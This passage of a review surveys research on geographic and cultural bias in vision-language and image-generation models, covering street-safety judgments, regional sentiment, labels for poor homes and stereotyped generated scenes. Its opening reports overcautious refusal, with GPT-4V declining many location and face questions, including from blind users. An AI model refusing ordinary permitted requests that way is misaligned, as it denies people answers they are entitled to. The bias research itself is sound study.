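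Refusal also has drawbacks. It can deny answers to people who asked about something else, as when GPT-4V declined many questions about the region where a household photograph came from. OpenAI called its rule "a conservative approach" and hoped to relax it in low-risk contexts. Blind and partially sighted people who tested the model through the app Be My Eyes had repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces and of the people around them. But a model can describe a woman's headscarf, her age range and the Arabic sign behind her without naming a nationality, so most of what these users wanted does not require that doubtful inference.

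Refusals can also hide bias. Thoughtworks notes that frequent refusals lower a model's toxicity score, and Zhao and Yamasaki object that evaluations often confuse refusing with being fair. If a model answers questions about a man in front of a church but refuses the same questions when he is in front of a mosque, the refusals are a form of unequal treatment.

The alternative is a hedged answer, such as "probably Moroccan". This may be well calibrated and useful for estimating how many people in 10,000 photographs are local. It is less useful for judging one person, because every tourist in Marrakesh gets the same "probably", and software that stores the answer as a label may drop the word. A better hedge separates the place from the person. The answer can describe the street as Moroccan-looking, list the visual evidence for that, and add that nothing in the picture shows whether the woman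 lives there. This helps someone trying to work out where an old family photograph was taken, and it leaves room for evidence about the person herself, such as a national team's uniform. Declining to answer, with a short explanation, seems right for questions about values or religion, because a setting is such weak evidence of either.

Neither policy covers unrequested guesses. A model may refuse to state a man's nationality when asked but still caption his photograph "a Moroccan man at a market". Researchers could test for this by requesting ordinary captions for the same person shown in each of the eight countries and counting how often the stated nationality changes with the background.

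## Judging a street as safe, wealthy, lively or depressing

Coordinates can show whether a model guessed a photograph's location correctly, but not whether the street looks safe. In *Urban Safety Perception Through the Lens of Large Multimodal Models*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) had the open model LLaVA 1.6 label street photographs as safe or unsafe and give three keywords for each label. Common keywords included "peaceful" for safe streets and "empty" and "isolated" for unsafe ones. All three words can describe a street with nobody on it, so the same empty street could be judged safe or unsafe.

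A bare pavement can seem tranquil or menacing, depending on what else influences the model's judgment. This may be something visible, such as trimmed hedges or broken windows. But the model may also guess which country the street is in and judge it by that country's reputation, so that the same pavement seems tranquil if the guess is Switzerland and menacing if it is Honduras.

Many experiments also ask a model to answer as a person from a certain country, which introduces another possible bias. A model can have a mistaken idea of a country's streets, or a mistaken idea of how people from that country see streets anywhere. Let $V(s, o, c)$ be the model's rating of scene *s* when the prompt describes the observer as *o* and gives the location as *c*. Then

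$$
\text{place effect} = V(s, o, c_1) - V(s, o, c_2)
$$

$$
\text{observer effect} = V(s, o_1, c) - V(s, o_2, c)
$$

Both differences are between ratings of the same picture. Comparing photographs from Nigeria with photographs from Norway also changes *s*, so a gap in the ratings may reflect real differences between the streets.

### One scene, eight observers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, varied the cultural background that models were asked to adopt when describing a street. They drew 3,000 street scenes from a pool of 29,144, balancing them by country, type of settlement and visual similarity. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each described every scene under eight prompts, in 55 to 75 words, producing 72,000 descriptions. One neutral prompt asked for a brief impression, and the other seven asked for the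 impression of "a person with a cultural background from" a region such as Sub-Saharan Africa. Every prompt told the model to rely on visible evidence and not to identify the exact location.

A text encoder turned each description into a vector. The researchers then measured the cosine distance between each regional description and the neutral description of the same scene. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way and grows as the texts diverge in meaning:

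$$
d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}
$$

The descriptions for an observer from Europe and Northern America were closest to the neutral ones, at an average distance of 0.134, compared with an average of 0.174 for the other six regions. This region was closest for all three models. In a test with 20 smaller regions and a separate set of 400 images, Northern America and Western Europe were closest.

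The default description therefore resembles what these models write for a European or North American observer. Oceania, which includes Australia and New Zealand, tied with Latin America and the Caribbean for the greatest distance, at 0.180, so the pattern isn't a simple split between Western and non-Western regions. The models may associate the word "Oceania" with Pacific islands. Cosine distance also reflects any change in wording, even an added remark about the heat that doesn't change the judgment of the street. A control prompt with an irrelevant detail, such as an observer who owns a bicycle, would show how much a description changes just because the prompt mentions an observer.

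Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with scores from 0 to 100 for how safe, lively, wealthy, beautiful, boring and depressing each scene looked. Compared with the neutral score, an observer from Europe and Northern America again changed the scores least, by 0.194 to 0.285 standard deviations depending on the model, and one from Sub-Saharan Africa changed them most, by 0.354 to 0.506. Scores for wealth changed most (0.141 to 0.215), followed by safety (0.134 to 0.193), while those for beauty changed by only 0.066 to 0.106. The figures for regions can't safely be compared with those for qualities because the two sets seem to use different averages. In one model, even the smallest regional change is larger than the change for wealth in any model.

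The simulated observers also tended to describe scenes from their own part of the world more positively. For each region, the researchers compared the tone of the matching observer's descriptions with that of the other six observers' descriptions of the same scenes. The matching observer was more positive in 19 of 21 combinations of model and region. The difference averaged 0.160 standard deviations for Northern Africa and Western Asia, 0.053 for Europe and Northern America, and about zero for Oceania.

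The prompts never stated where a scene was, so this result suggests that a model's guess about the place can affect its verdict. To favour scenes from the simulated person's home region, the model has to pick up something in the picture that links it to that region. But it need not identify the region. When simulating a North African, it may favour dry, pale streets wherever they are.

### Which regions receive warmer descriptions

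Zhao and colleagues used the neutral prompt to compare how positively the models described scenes from different regions. Each description received a score from −1 to 1, equal to the probability that its tone was positive minus the probability that it was negative, as estimated by a sentiment classifier. The table shows ten of the 20 regions.

| Region shown in the scene | Mean sentiment | Lowest and highest model |
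|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.968 | 0.951–0.997 |
| Pacific islands | 0.949 | 0.907–0.972 |
| Northern America | 0.918 | 0.826–0.971 |
| Western Europe | 0.916 | 0.835–0.970 |
| Middle Africa | 0.915 | 0.776–0.992 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.890 | 0.820–0.953 |
| Northern Africa | 0.837 | 0.564–0.975 |
| Central Asia | 0.801 | 0.558–0.956 |
| Western Africa | 0.798 | 0.580–0.911 |
| Caribbean | 0.772 | 0.508–0.970 |

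The ten lowest-ranked regions are Eastern Europe and nine regions in what the researchers call the Global South. But five Global South regions are in the top ten: the Pacific islands, Middle Africa, South-eastern Asia, Central America and Eastern Africa. Middle Africa is level with Western Europe and slightly above Northern and Southern Europe.

The models also differ from one another more than the regions do. The highest and lowest regional averages are about 0.20 apart, while the models' averages for the Caribbean are 0.46 apart. One model described Caribbean streets as warmly as Australian ones. The Caribbean had only 76 images, the fewest of any region, so its position is uncertain.

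All of these scores are high, and even the typical description of a Caribbean street was positive in tone. If the classifier scored nearly every text close to 1 or −1, as such programs often do, fewer than 2 percent of the descriptions were negative where the average was 0.968, and about 11 percent were negative where it was 0.772.

Real differences between the scenes could produce such a ranking, because a sample with more unfinished roads and fewer trees will get gloomier descriptions even from a model with no bias about the country. The researchers therefore adjusted the averages for visual cluster (a group of scenes that look broadly alike). Western Africa's average rose from 0.798 to 0.848, Central Asia's from 0.801 to 0.839, the Caribbean's from 0.772 to 0.803 and Eastern Africa's from 0.895 to 0.915. The regional pattern remained, so the mix of scene types explains only part of it.

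The clusters are coarse, though, so two streets of low concrete houses can share a cluster even if one of them has potholes and an open drain. Any difference that remains after the adjustment may come from such details or from a model recognizing the region. A stricter test would compare pairs of streets whose condition people cannot tell apart.

### Homes that models called slums

Concern about the words that models attach to poor places is older than these systems. Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024), in *Digital divides in scene recognition*, studied nearly a million photographs of homes, mostly from Airbnb, and checked that none showed people. They classed nine labels as potentially offensive for a home, including "slum", "ruin", "landfill" and "jail cell".

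Six older image classifiers labeled about 1,200 photographs from Dollar Street, choosing from a fixed list of scene types. For 27 percent of the photographs, at least one of the nine labels was among a classifier's top five predictions. These labels were more common on photographs of poorer families and less developed countries. The list contributed to this, because a classifier can choose "slum" only if the list includes it.

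GPT-4V, which wrote its own labels, gave offensive ones to 3 percent of homes in the least developed group of countries and to none in the most developed group. It gave vague labels such as "room" or "dwelling" to 37 percent of homes in the least developed group and 5 percent in the most developed. Greene and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less certain about poorer homes, or that OpenAI may have trained it to avoid offence by being vague.

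They also tested CLIP by comparing its vectors for the photographs with those for 20 positive and 20 negative words. Photographs of poorer homes were closer to the negative words. For both CLIP and GPT-4V, a family's income predicted the result, and the country's level of development made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for income. This suggests that the results depend on visible poverty rather than the country's reputation, so a poor home in a rich country would get much the same treatment as one in a poor country.

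### Models and people describing Britain and Ireland

A model's tone is easier to interpret when compared with human descriptions of the same places. Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 pictures from Geograph Britain and Ireland, a volunteer project that collects photographs and descriptions for every square kilometre of the two islands. Telling the models that the observer was from the United Kingdom made their texts only slightly more similar to the volunteers' descriptions. The cosine distance between them fell by 0.005 to 0.016 and remained above 0.5.

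The human texts were more varied than the models'. Their average distance from the centre of their group was 0.734, compared with 0.391 to 0.418 for the models. About 69 percent of the two-word sequences in the human texts were distinct, compared with 34 to 39 percent in the models'. The human texts were also less positive, with an average sentiment of 0.387, compared with 0.823 to 0.975 for the models.

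Some of this contrast comes from the difference in tasks. The many volunteers each wrote for their own purposes, and a note on the age of a bridge has no particular tone. Each model followed one prompt that fixed the length and asked for an overall impression. Giving people the same prompt would show how much of the sameness and cheerfulness comes from the models. Without that test, the comparison is good evidence that model texts can't replace such an archive, but weaker evidence that model descriptions of streets are too favourable.

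### Simulated observers and danger

Place Pulse 2.0 is a larger human benchmark for safety judgments, with 110,988 street images of 56 cities, taken between 2007 and 2012. Online volunteers chose which of two images looked safer, and an algorithm turned their choices into scores. In the first version of their study, Beneduce and colleagues counted images with above-average scores as safe and compared these labels with those from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its "safe" labels that were right with the share of safe streets it found, was 59.2 percent.

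The F1 score ranged from 72.3 percent in Minneapolis to 27.4 percent in Rio de Janeiro. The model labelled 81.7 percent of images unsafe in Rio, compared with 9.5 percent in Denver. The pictures differ between cities, and F1 tends to be low where few images count as safe, so these differences do not establish a bias against Rio.

The researchers then told LLaVA that the observer had been born and raised in one of 32 countries, and had it judge all the images again for each country. With no observer specified, it had labelled about 34 percent of the images unsafe. The share was 19.7 percent for an observer from Singapore, 21.1 percent for Canada, 37.1 percent for Mexico, 39.3 percent for South Africa and 40.2 percent for Botswana. Naming a rich country could lower the share by up to 14 points, while naming Botswana raised it by less than 7. France is an exception among the rich countries,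 because the researchers' analysis grouped it with Mexico, South Africa and Botswana.

Every simulated observer judged the same pictures, so the difference comes from the observer's nationality and doesn't show how LLaVA rates streets in Botswana. The model's explanations for observers from countries with more crime often cited poor lighting, neglect or a lack of pedestrians. One can imagine the opposite stereotype, in which someone used to danger finds an empty street in Toronto reassuring.

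A later version of the study tests four models, including GPT-5.1, and replaces nationality with race and ethnicity. It uses 1,530 images with at least 22 votes each. A White observer changed the share of unsafe labels by no more than three percentage points in any model, while a Black observer raised it by up to 23 points and a Native American observer by up to 37. The observer's identity affected how many streets the models called unsafe much more than it affected the ranking of cities. Beneduce and colleagues conclude that the results show "persona sensitivity, not demographic fidelity", because they had no ratings of these images broken down by racial or ethnic group.

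The four models had F1 scores between 65 and 69 percent, but a program that answered "safe" every time would score about 66 percent, because almost half of the images counted as safe. The models also broadly reproduced the volunteers' ranking of the cities, which is stronger evidence that they agree with people. The researchers report that the models call too few streets unsafe, but the researchers divided the images at the median score, which makes half of them unsafe by definition. The volunteers said only which of two streets looked safer, and they may have considered both perfectly safe.

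This limitation also affects the best available check on the simulated nationalities. In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States about 400 street images. Median safety scores differed clearly between the cities shown but hardly differed by where the participants lived. Because these participants also chose between pairs of images, a group that found every street dangerous would have much the same median score as one that found every street safe. The similar scores therefore don't establish that LLaVA invented the contrast between Singaporean and Botswanan observers. A direct test would have people from Singapore and Botswana label single images as safe or unsafe.

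Zhao and colleagues used this survey to test whether models reproduce disagreements between people of different ages, genders and countries. In 81.7 percent of cases, the models chose the same one of two streets for every group, which removed the disagreement. LLaVA, by contrast, may exaggerate how much nationalities differ in how often they see danger.

Even when a model's ratings match people's average rating, that average depends on who was surveyed. *Nationally representative, locally misaligned*, a study by Bollen, Higton and Sands, compared models' ratings of Detroit streets with those of 800 people across the United States and more than 2,400 local people. The study is described in *Detecting biases in GenAI models' perceptions of urban neighborhoods*, a summary from the social-science data archive ICPSR.

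### One street with six city names

Testing the place effect requires using the same street image and changing only its stated location. *UrbanFeel* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 street images. It assigned each image in turn to Cape Town, Kuala Lumpur, Mexico City, Milan, Paris and Washington, D.C., and compared the models' judgments with those for the same image without a city name.

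The city labels changed most models' answers, but in different directions. LLaVA 1.6 and DeepSeek-VL2 became more positive for most cities, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL became less positive, and Phi-4's answers hardly changed. Cities in the Global North received slightly better judgments on average. But GPT-4o called streets wealthy much less often when the label was Paris or Milan, sometimes less often than when it was Cape Town. It judged streets positively slightly more often when the label was Mexico City.

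He et al. suggest that the city's name raises expectations that an ordinary or ageing street fails to meet. If so, GPT-4o was judging whether the street looked wealthy for Paris. A simple stereotype would have the opposite effect, with a rich city's name making everything in it look richer. Raised expectations would also complicate any audit that relies on regional averages, since a model could mark down a Parisian side street because it associates Paris with wealth.

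The experiment is small, and its results are reported without margins of error. The images came from a collection that includes Paris, Washington and Kuala Lumpur, so a label could be true for one image and contradict a visible sign in another. The labels named cities rather than countries, and the researchers did not separate empty streets from busy ones. A further experiment could test whether the country name changes a model's description of a deserted street from "peaceful" to "unsafe". It would label the same image with several real countries and an invented one as a control, without specifying the observer. Changing the number of people in the picture would be a separate test.

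If a model judged the same street differently when given a different country name, that would not always be a mistake. Crime rates vary by country, so the name may reasonably affect an answer about the risk of walking there. It is much less relevant to whether the street looks beautiful or depressing.

### Names without pictures

Experiments without pictures remove visible differences. Wongso and colleagues gave six models the coordinates or names of 2,000 places around the world and had them rate the residents' attractiveness, intelligence, likability, morality and work ethic. These models, which include a version of GPT-6 Luna, assign a probability to each possible rating instead of writing text. A location is no basis for such ratings, so an unbiased model should give every place the same score or vary its scores at random. All six models gave lower ratings on all five qualities to places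 with worse socioeconomic conditions, as measured by infant mortality.

Safety is harder to assess because real risk differs between places. Nguyen and Lin (2026) addressed this in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* by comparing models' ratings with crime records. Seven language models rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Most models' ratings hardly varied when the prompt gave only coordinates, but varied much more when it gave the neighbourhood's name. Every model tended to give lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more violent crime, so the names carried real information.

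The ratings also fell with the share of Black residents in Chicago and of Hispanic residents in Los Angeles. In Chicago, the share of Black residents and the crime rate are so closely correlated (0.75) that their effects cannot be separated. The effects of ethnicity and crime can be separated in Los Angeles, where Nguyen and Lin paired neighbourhoods that were at least half Hispanic with neighbourhoods that were at most a quarter Hispanic and had nearly the same violent crime rate. The models tended to rate the more Hispanic neighbourhood as less safe. Across the city, the effect remained in all seven models after the researchers controlled for crime and income.

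Police records partly reflect where officers patrol, which could make some neighbourhoods look more dangerous than they are. The researchers therefore compared offences that depend heavily on policing with homicide, which police almost always record. The models' excess caution followed homicide more closely than the other offences, so uneven policing does not seem to explain it. Models that were better at telling a city's neighbourhoods apart also showed larger demographic effects, so knowing a place better did not make their judgments fairer.

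Removing the neighbourhood's name removed the bias, but also the link between the judgements and real crime. Location is harder to remove from photographs. A user can leave out the caption and coordinates, but a model that recognises Lagos from the buildings, plants and road markings may still judge the street as if the prompt had named the city.

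## From a country's name to a picture: crowded and empty places

A text-to-image model has to fill in any details its prompt doesn't specify. If it often draws dirt roads for Nigeria but rarely for Norway, it associates dirt roads with Nigeria. Generated pictures can therefore reveal associations that nobody thought to test, whereas an experimenter who adds a flag or a person to an image has to choose the cue in advance.

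Generated pictures are weaker evidence about geolocation. They show how likely a cue is given a country, P(cue | country), while a geolocator has to estimate how likely a country is given a cue, P(country | cue), which also depends on base rates. The model that generates the pictures may also be different from the one that guesses the country, with different training data.

The shares in generated pictures can also be more extreme than anything the model learned. Many generators use a technique called guidance, which pushes a picture towards the features that set its prompt apart from others. In an idealised form, the chance of drawing a street of type *t* for country *c* is proportional to

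$$
P(t \mid c) \times \left( \frac{P(t \mid c)}{P(t)} \right)^{w-1}
$$

where $P(t \mid c)$ is the share the model learned for that country, $P(t)$ is the share among all its pictures, and *w* is the strength of the guidance. At *w* = 2, this has the same form as Bordalo and colleagues' account of human stereotypes, with all pictures as the reference group. If the learned share of empty streets is 40 percent for a country and 20 percent overall, a strength of 4 raises the country's share to 93 percent. Real generators follow this formula only roughly. Still, 93 empty streets in 100 pictures would not mean that the model had learned that 93 percent of the country's streets are empty.

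### Objects and crowds in DALLE Street

The closest published result to the empty-street cue comes from *Crossroads of Continents* (2024), which also compared rich and poor homes. Mukherjee and colleagues used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to generate 9,935 pictures of 67 countries. They called the collection DALLE Street, but it has no category for streets. Its ten subjects are cars, family snapshots, front doors, homes, kitchens, plates of food, cups and glasses, social drinks, wall decorations and wardrobes. Each prompt asked for "a typical scene" of the subject in the named country, "culturally accurate and detailed". The word "typical" encourages clichés, so a plainer prompt might have produced fewer.

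To find the objects DALL-E 3 ties to each country, the researchers had GPT-4V list what was in each picture and scored the objects by tf-idf, a measure from text search. In its usual form, the score of object *a* for country *c* is

$$
\text{tf-idf}(a, c) = n_{a,c} \times \log \frac{N}{d_a}
$$

where $n_{a,c}$ is the number of times the object appears in pictures of the country, *N* is the number of countries, and $d_a$ is the number of countries in whose pictures it appears at all. This invented example uses 67 countries and natural logarithms:

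| Object in pictures of Bolivia | Appearances | Countries with the object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 120 | 67 | 0 |
| Palm tree | 30 | 40 | 15.5 |
| Llama | 10 | 2 | 35.1 |

The real lists included pretzels for Austria and zinnias for Bolivia, and palm trees were overrepresented in pictures of tropical countries in general. When annotators checked 100 pictures, they found over 90 percent of the listed objects in them but considered only 60 to 70 percent culturally relevant. Greek pictures were also unusually blue, probably because of the sea, and Dutch ones were unusually red, probably because of tulip fields.

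Tf-idf gives high scores to whatever is distinctive, even in accurate pictures, so a high score alone does not show a stereotype. Real photographs from Bolivia would also contain more llamas than photographs from Denmark. To show exaggeration, one would have to compare how often an object appears in generated pictures and in real photographs of the same subjects.

The same problem affects the people counts. GPT-4V gave an exact number for anything that appeared fewer than ten times and otherwise answered "more than 10". The researchers grouped the pictures into those with fewer than 5 people, 5 to 10, and more than 10. Most pictures fell into the lowest or highest group. African countries tended to have many pictures in the highest group, and European countries in the lowest. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that DALL-E 3 may associate Africa with collectivist societies and Europe with individualistic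 ones.

Three annotators checked a sample of 100 pictures and mostly agreed with the counts, so miscounting is unlikely to explain the pattern. But the paper compares the counts with national population densities, which are a poor guide to how many people should appear in a picture of a kitchen. Household size is a better benchmark for family snapshots, and households are larger in much of Africa than in Europe. The study also used Dollar Street, a collection of real photographs that covers the same ten subjects. Counting the people in those photographs would show whether DALL-E 3 exaggerates a real difference.

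The groups also don't distinguish empty scenes from sparsely populated ones, since a deserted yard and a yard with four people both have fewer than five people. The annotators' instructions describe the lowest group as "1-5", so pictures with nobody in them may have been left out of the count. The result therefore concerns crowds, mostly in domestic scenes, and does not show that DALL-E 3 draws empty streets for Europe. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of countries for a newer generator.

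DALLE Street provides some evidence that models which guess locations share the image generator's associations. LLaVA named the right world region for 78.1 percent of the generated pictures but only 36.8 percent of the Dollar Street photographs, and GPT-4V did so for 56.3 and 36.3 percent. Generated pictures apparently contain more of the cues these models rely on. The gap does not measure stereotyping directly, because the two collections have different mixes of countries and the generated pictures may include obvious clues such as flags. The researchers also did not test whether a crowd by itself makes either model more likely to answer "Africa".

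### Streets by country and city

Other studies asked models to draw streets. In *Generative AI May Prefer to Present National-level Characteristics of Cities*, Ye (2023) tested Wenxin Yige, an image generator from the Chinese company Baidu. Ye first had it draw 500 pictures each of "economically underdeveloped", "economically developed", "traditional" and "modern" cities, then used them to train one classifier to separate underdeveloped from developed cities and another to separate traditional from modern ones. The first classified 93 of 100 test pictures correctly, and the second 97 of 100. Ye then had Wenxin draw 100 street views for each of 25 countries and ran both classifiers on them.

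| Countries named in the prompt | Share classified as developed | Modern or traditional |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries in North America and Oceania | Over 80% | Largely modern |
| Developed countries in Europe | Over 80% | Mostly traditional |
| China and Japan | 75–80% | 30–40% modern |
| Latin American countries | 50–75% | Mostly traditional |
| Other Asian and African countries | Under 50% | Under 50% modern |

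The classifiers were trained on Wenxin's own pictures, so their scores compare its images with other images it made. A low score for an African country means Wenxin draws that country's streets much as it draws "underdeveloped" cities, which it depicts as disorderly, with old, run-down buildings. Ye argues that the results follow continents more closely than countries, and points out that 14 of the 20 countries with the most skyscrapers are developing ones.

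The ranking could reflect real differences in wealth. It would be better evidence of a stereotype if the pictures of a country all looked alike. Ye reports that the classifiers' confidence stayed within a narrow range for most countries, but this is only an indirect measure of variety, because a classifier can label a market, a housing estate and a mountain village "traditional" with equal confidence.

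In 2023, Victoria Turk tested the image generator Midjourney for the technology news site Rest of World, using 100 pictures each of a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food for each of six countries. The street prompts named capital cities. Almost all the streets in Beijing had red paper lanterns, many in Jakarta had skyscrapers behind them, and those in New Delhi commonly showed smog and rubbish. One New Delhi picture seemed to show a riot, with a crowd of men, fire and smoke. Most of the houses in Nigeria were in visible disrepair. New Delhi has serious air pollution, so smog is a fair detail in some pictures. The article described these details but did not count them or compare the pictures with photographs.

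When a prompt names only a country, image generators can show less of its variety than they are able to produce. In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025) used two open models to generate 150 street views for each American state, each state capital and "USA". They turned the pictures into vectors and measured the Fréchet distance between places, which compares both the average picture and the spread around it. States with similar landscapes, such as the desert states of the Southwest, often grouped together, but the "USA" pictures mostly resembled those of urban states. For FLUX.1-schnell, the distance from "USA" was 332 for New Jersey and 2,595 for Hawaii. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it was 414 for Illinois and 3,353 for Arizona.

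Most Americans live in urban areas, so a city street is a reasonable choice for a single picture, but less so for nearly all of 150 pictures. Some of the distance may also come from the state pictures, since a model that fills every Hawaiian street with palm trees makes Hawaii look more different from the rest of the country than it is. For some small capitals, the models seem to have responded to the name instead of the place. For example, Stable Diffusion gave Olympia, in Washington state, architecture like ancient Greece's.

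For *GeoDiv*, the largest recent test, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four open models draw 160,000 pictures of ten subjects, such as cars, houses and shopfronts, in 16 countries. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer questions about each picture. The road was dirt or gravel in 77 percent of the pictures of cars in Nigeria. It was paved in 85 percent of the American ones, so at most 15 percent showed dirt or gravel, and the models drew such roads at least five times as often for Nigeria as for the United States. Judging whether this ratio is exaggerated would require the same percentages for photographs of cars in the two countries.

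Gemini also rated each picture from 1 to 5 for wealth and for upkeep. It gave low ratings to pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia, and high ratings to those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The wealth ratings agreed fairly well with those of people from the countries shown, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But the researchers could not find enough participants for Nigeria and Turkey, so they could not check Nigeria's low ratings against those of local people. Gemini may also have recognised the country in a picture and lowered its rating for that reason, as some models do when a prompt names a place.

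### Words added to the prompt

In many commercial systems, a language model expands or translates the prompt before the system draws anything. People who use these systems through a website usually cannot see the new version or turn this step off. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether stereotypes enter at this step. Its benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room". The researchers translated these into 14 other languages and added place names to make 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. With the 280 originals, this gives 8,960 prompts.

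They submitted all the prompts to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5, and collected the rewritten versions. To measure how much naming a place changes the rewriting, they computed the cosine distance between the rewritten prompts with and without a place. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Prompts in Finnish about Finland reached 0.47. The systems' default is therefore closest to an American scene. Part of the gap may come from translation, because the American and British prompts stayed in English.

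A second score, for flattening, measures whether the rewriting gives a country the same few words whatever the subject. It averages the share of a country's added vocabulary that is distinctive to that country and the share of its prompts that contain at least one of its ten most distinctive words. If 20 percent of the added vocabulary is distinctive and the top ten words appear in 90 percent of the prompts, the score is 0.55.

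The table shows the three most distinctive words that each system added for some of the places.

| Place and language | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image 1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon, French | tropical, africa, rainforest | african, tropical, vegetation | plantain, tropical, african |
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx | pyramid, palm, arab | pyramid, koshary, palm |
| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake | nordic, snowy, winter | pine, nordic, snow |
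| Germany, German | timber, pretzel, beer | timber, european, pretzel | timber, pretzel, stein |
| Switzerland, German | alps, chalet, alpine | alps, alpine, mountain | alps, chalet, snow |
| United States, English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle | suburban, porch, autumn | cab, suburban, brownstone |

The images often included details that had nothing to do with the subject of the prompt. GPT-Image placed "a lawyer in Finland" in front of snow-dusted buildings, and DALL-E 3 showed a person doing sports in Egypt as a runner along the Nile with pyramids in the background.

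The abstract describes flattening as a problem for non-Western and non-Anglophone places, but Swiss and Nordic prompts had the highest scores. For them, the top ten words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of prompts. This result depends partly on the formula, which averages two shares. Urman and colleagues write that only high values on both shares indicate flattening, but averaging lets a high value on one offset a low value on the other, as it does for Switzerland. Multiplying the shares would avoid this. The Swiss words are still a clear example of a stereotype that doesn't suggest poverty.

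To test whether the added words change the pictures, the researchers gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, two open models that do not rewrite prompts. They used English prompts about Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the same settings for both versions. A vision-language model then described every picture. With the rewritten prompts, the descriptions' average flattening score across the four countries rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX. For each model, 13 to 15 words became significantly more common and only one or two became rarer. Words that were distinctive only with the rewritten prompts included "outback" and "kangaroo" for Australia, "cobblestone" and "pub" for the United Kingdom, and "marigold" and "taj" for India.

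This is good evidence that rewriting causes some of the stereotyping, because only the prompt differed between the two versions. But rewriting does not cause all of it, since the image models drew bindis, dhotis and curry for India even with the original prompts. In the three commercial systems, an average of 33 to 46 percent of the distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The rest must have come from the image models or from the model that described the pictures.

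The experiment's rewritten prompts all came from GPT-Image, for which the researchers had chosen a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to do the rewriting. A larger model might add fewer clichés. The researchers repeated the comparison for Switzerland, and rewriting again moved the pictures away from the version without a place. But a rewritten prompt is also longer and more detailed, which would move the pictures even if none of the details were Swiss, so the appearance of lederhosen and fondue is more informative than how far the pictures moved.

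Rewriting may also have caused the crowds in DALLE Street, since DALL-E 3 could have turned "family snapshots in Ghana" into a request for a large family before drawing it. In WORLDVIEW, no place's ten most distinctive words refer to crowds or empty streets, but the benchmark's only African countries are Cameroon, Egypt and Morocco. Urman and colleagues released the rewritten prompts, so others could count words such as "bustling" and "deserted" for each country.

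### The language of the prompt

The language of a prompt can bring in national scenery even when the prompt names another country. In *SoS*, short for "surface over semantics", Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) used prompts such as "a photo of a German person" with 171 national and cultural identities. Native speakers translated them from English into 13 other languages, and seven open models drew the pictures. For a picture with vector *e*, the researchers calculated

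$$
\text{SoS} = \cos(m_c, e) - \cos(u_l, e)
$$

where $m_c$ is the average vector of all pictures for identity *c*, in any language, and $u_l$ is the average vector of all pictures for prompts in language *l*. In an invented case, a picture for a Finnish prompt about a German person has a similarity of 0.60 to the German average and 0.66 to the average for Finnish prompts. Its score is −0.06, so the language influenced the picture more than the requested identity did.

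Six of the seven models had negative average scores, the lowest being −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. AltDiffusion, which was trained on several languages, averaged 0.05. In a validation test, the score agreed with people's choices for 74 percent of pictures. The paper reports that all but one of the models had a "strong" tendency to follow the language in at least two languages. But it defines "strong" as being in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so about a quarter of combinations would qualify however small the effect was.

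With Finnish prompts, models often placed people in snowy forests, and trees appeared in more than 68 percent of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures. With Amharic prompts, more than 20 percent of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures had descriptions with words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". Only a few of the 171 identities are connected with Finland or Ethiopia, so the scenery must have come mainly from the language. Holtermann and colleagues repeated the test in seven languages with houses instead of people, and the scores correlated closely with those for people (0.88).

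Some of these results reflect poor language processing rather than associations with a country. Kandinsky 3, which was trained on two languages, often drew dreamlike scenes with butterflies for prompts in other languages, including Hindi, Korean and Amharic. The prompt's language influenced AltDiffusion's images most for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, none of which was part of its explicit training. A model that can process only a little of an Amharic sentence may detect the script and draw what usually accompanies it. The picture is still a stereotype, but better language training might remove it without changing what the model associates with the word "Ethiopia".

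The commercial systems in WORLDVIEW handle non-English prompts differently. DALL-E 3 and Imagen returned every rewritten prompt in English, so their image models probably never received the original language. GPT-Image kept 52.6 percent of its rewritten prompts in languages other than English. But every non-English prompt in WORLDVIEW named a place, so the results cannot show what these systems draw when language is the only clue.

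### Remedies and their side effects

Since rewriting prompts adds stereotypes, a company could change the rewriting instructions without retraining the image model. Urman and colleagues leave open whether this would be enough, and the Indian pictures suggest it would not. Rewriting can also add too much variety. DALL-E 3 turned the prompt "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* reports that Adobe's Firefly seems to rewrite prompts to vary skin tone and gender, sometimes with comical results. Firefly also adapts pictures to the user's country, but it gave German presidential candidates a background of national flags that looked more American than German. FlowingData's *National identity stereotypes through generative AI* (2024)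 mentions the "forced diversity" of Google's Gemini as the opposite of converging on stereotypes.

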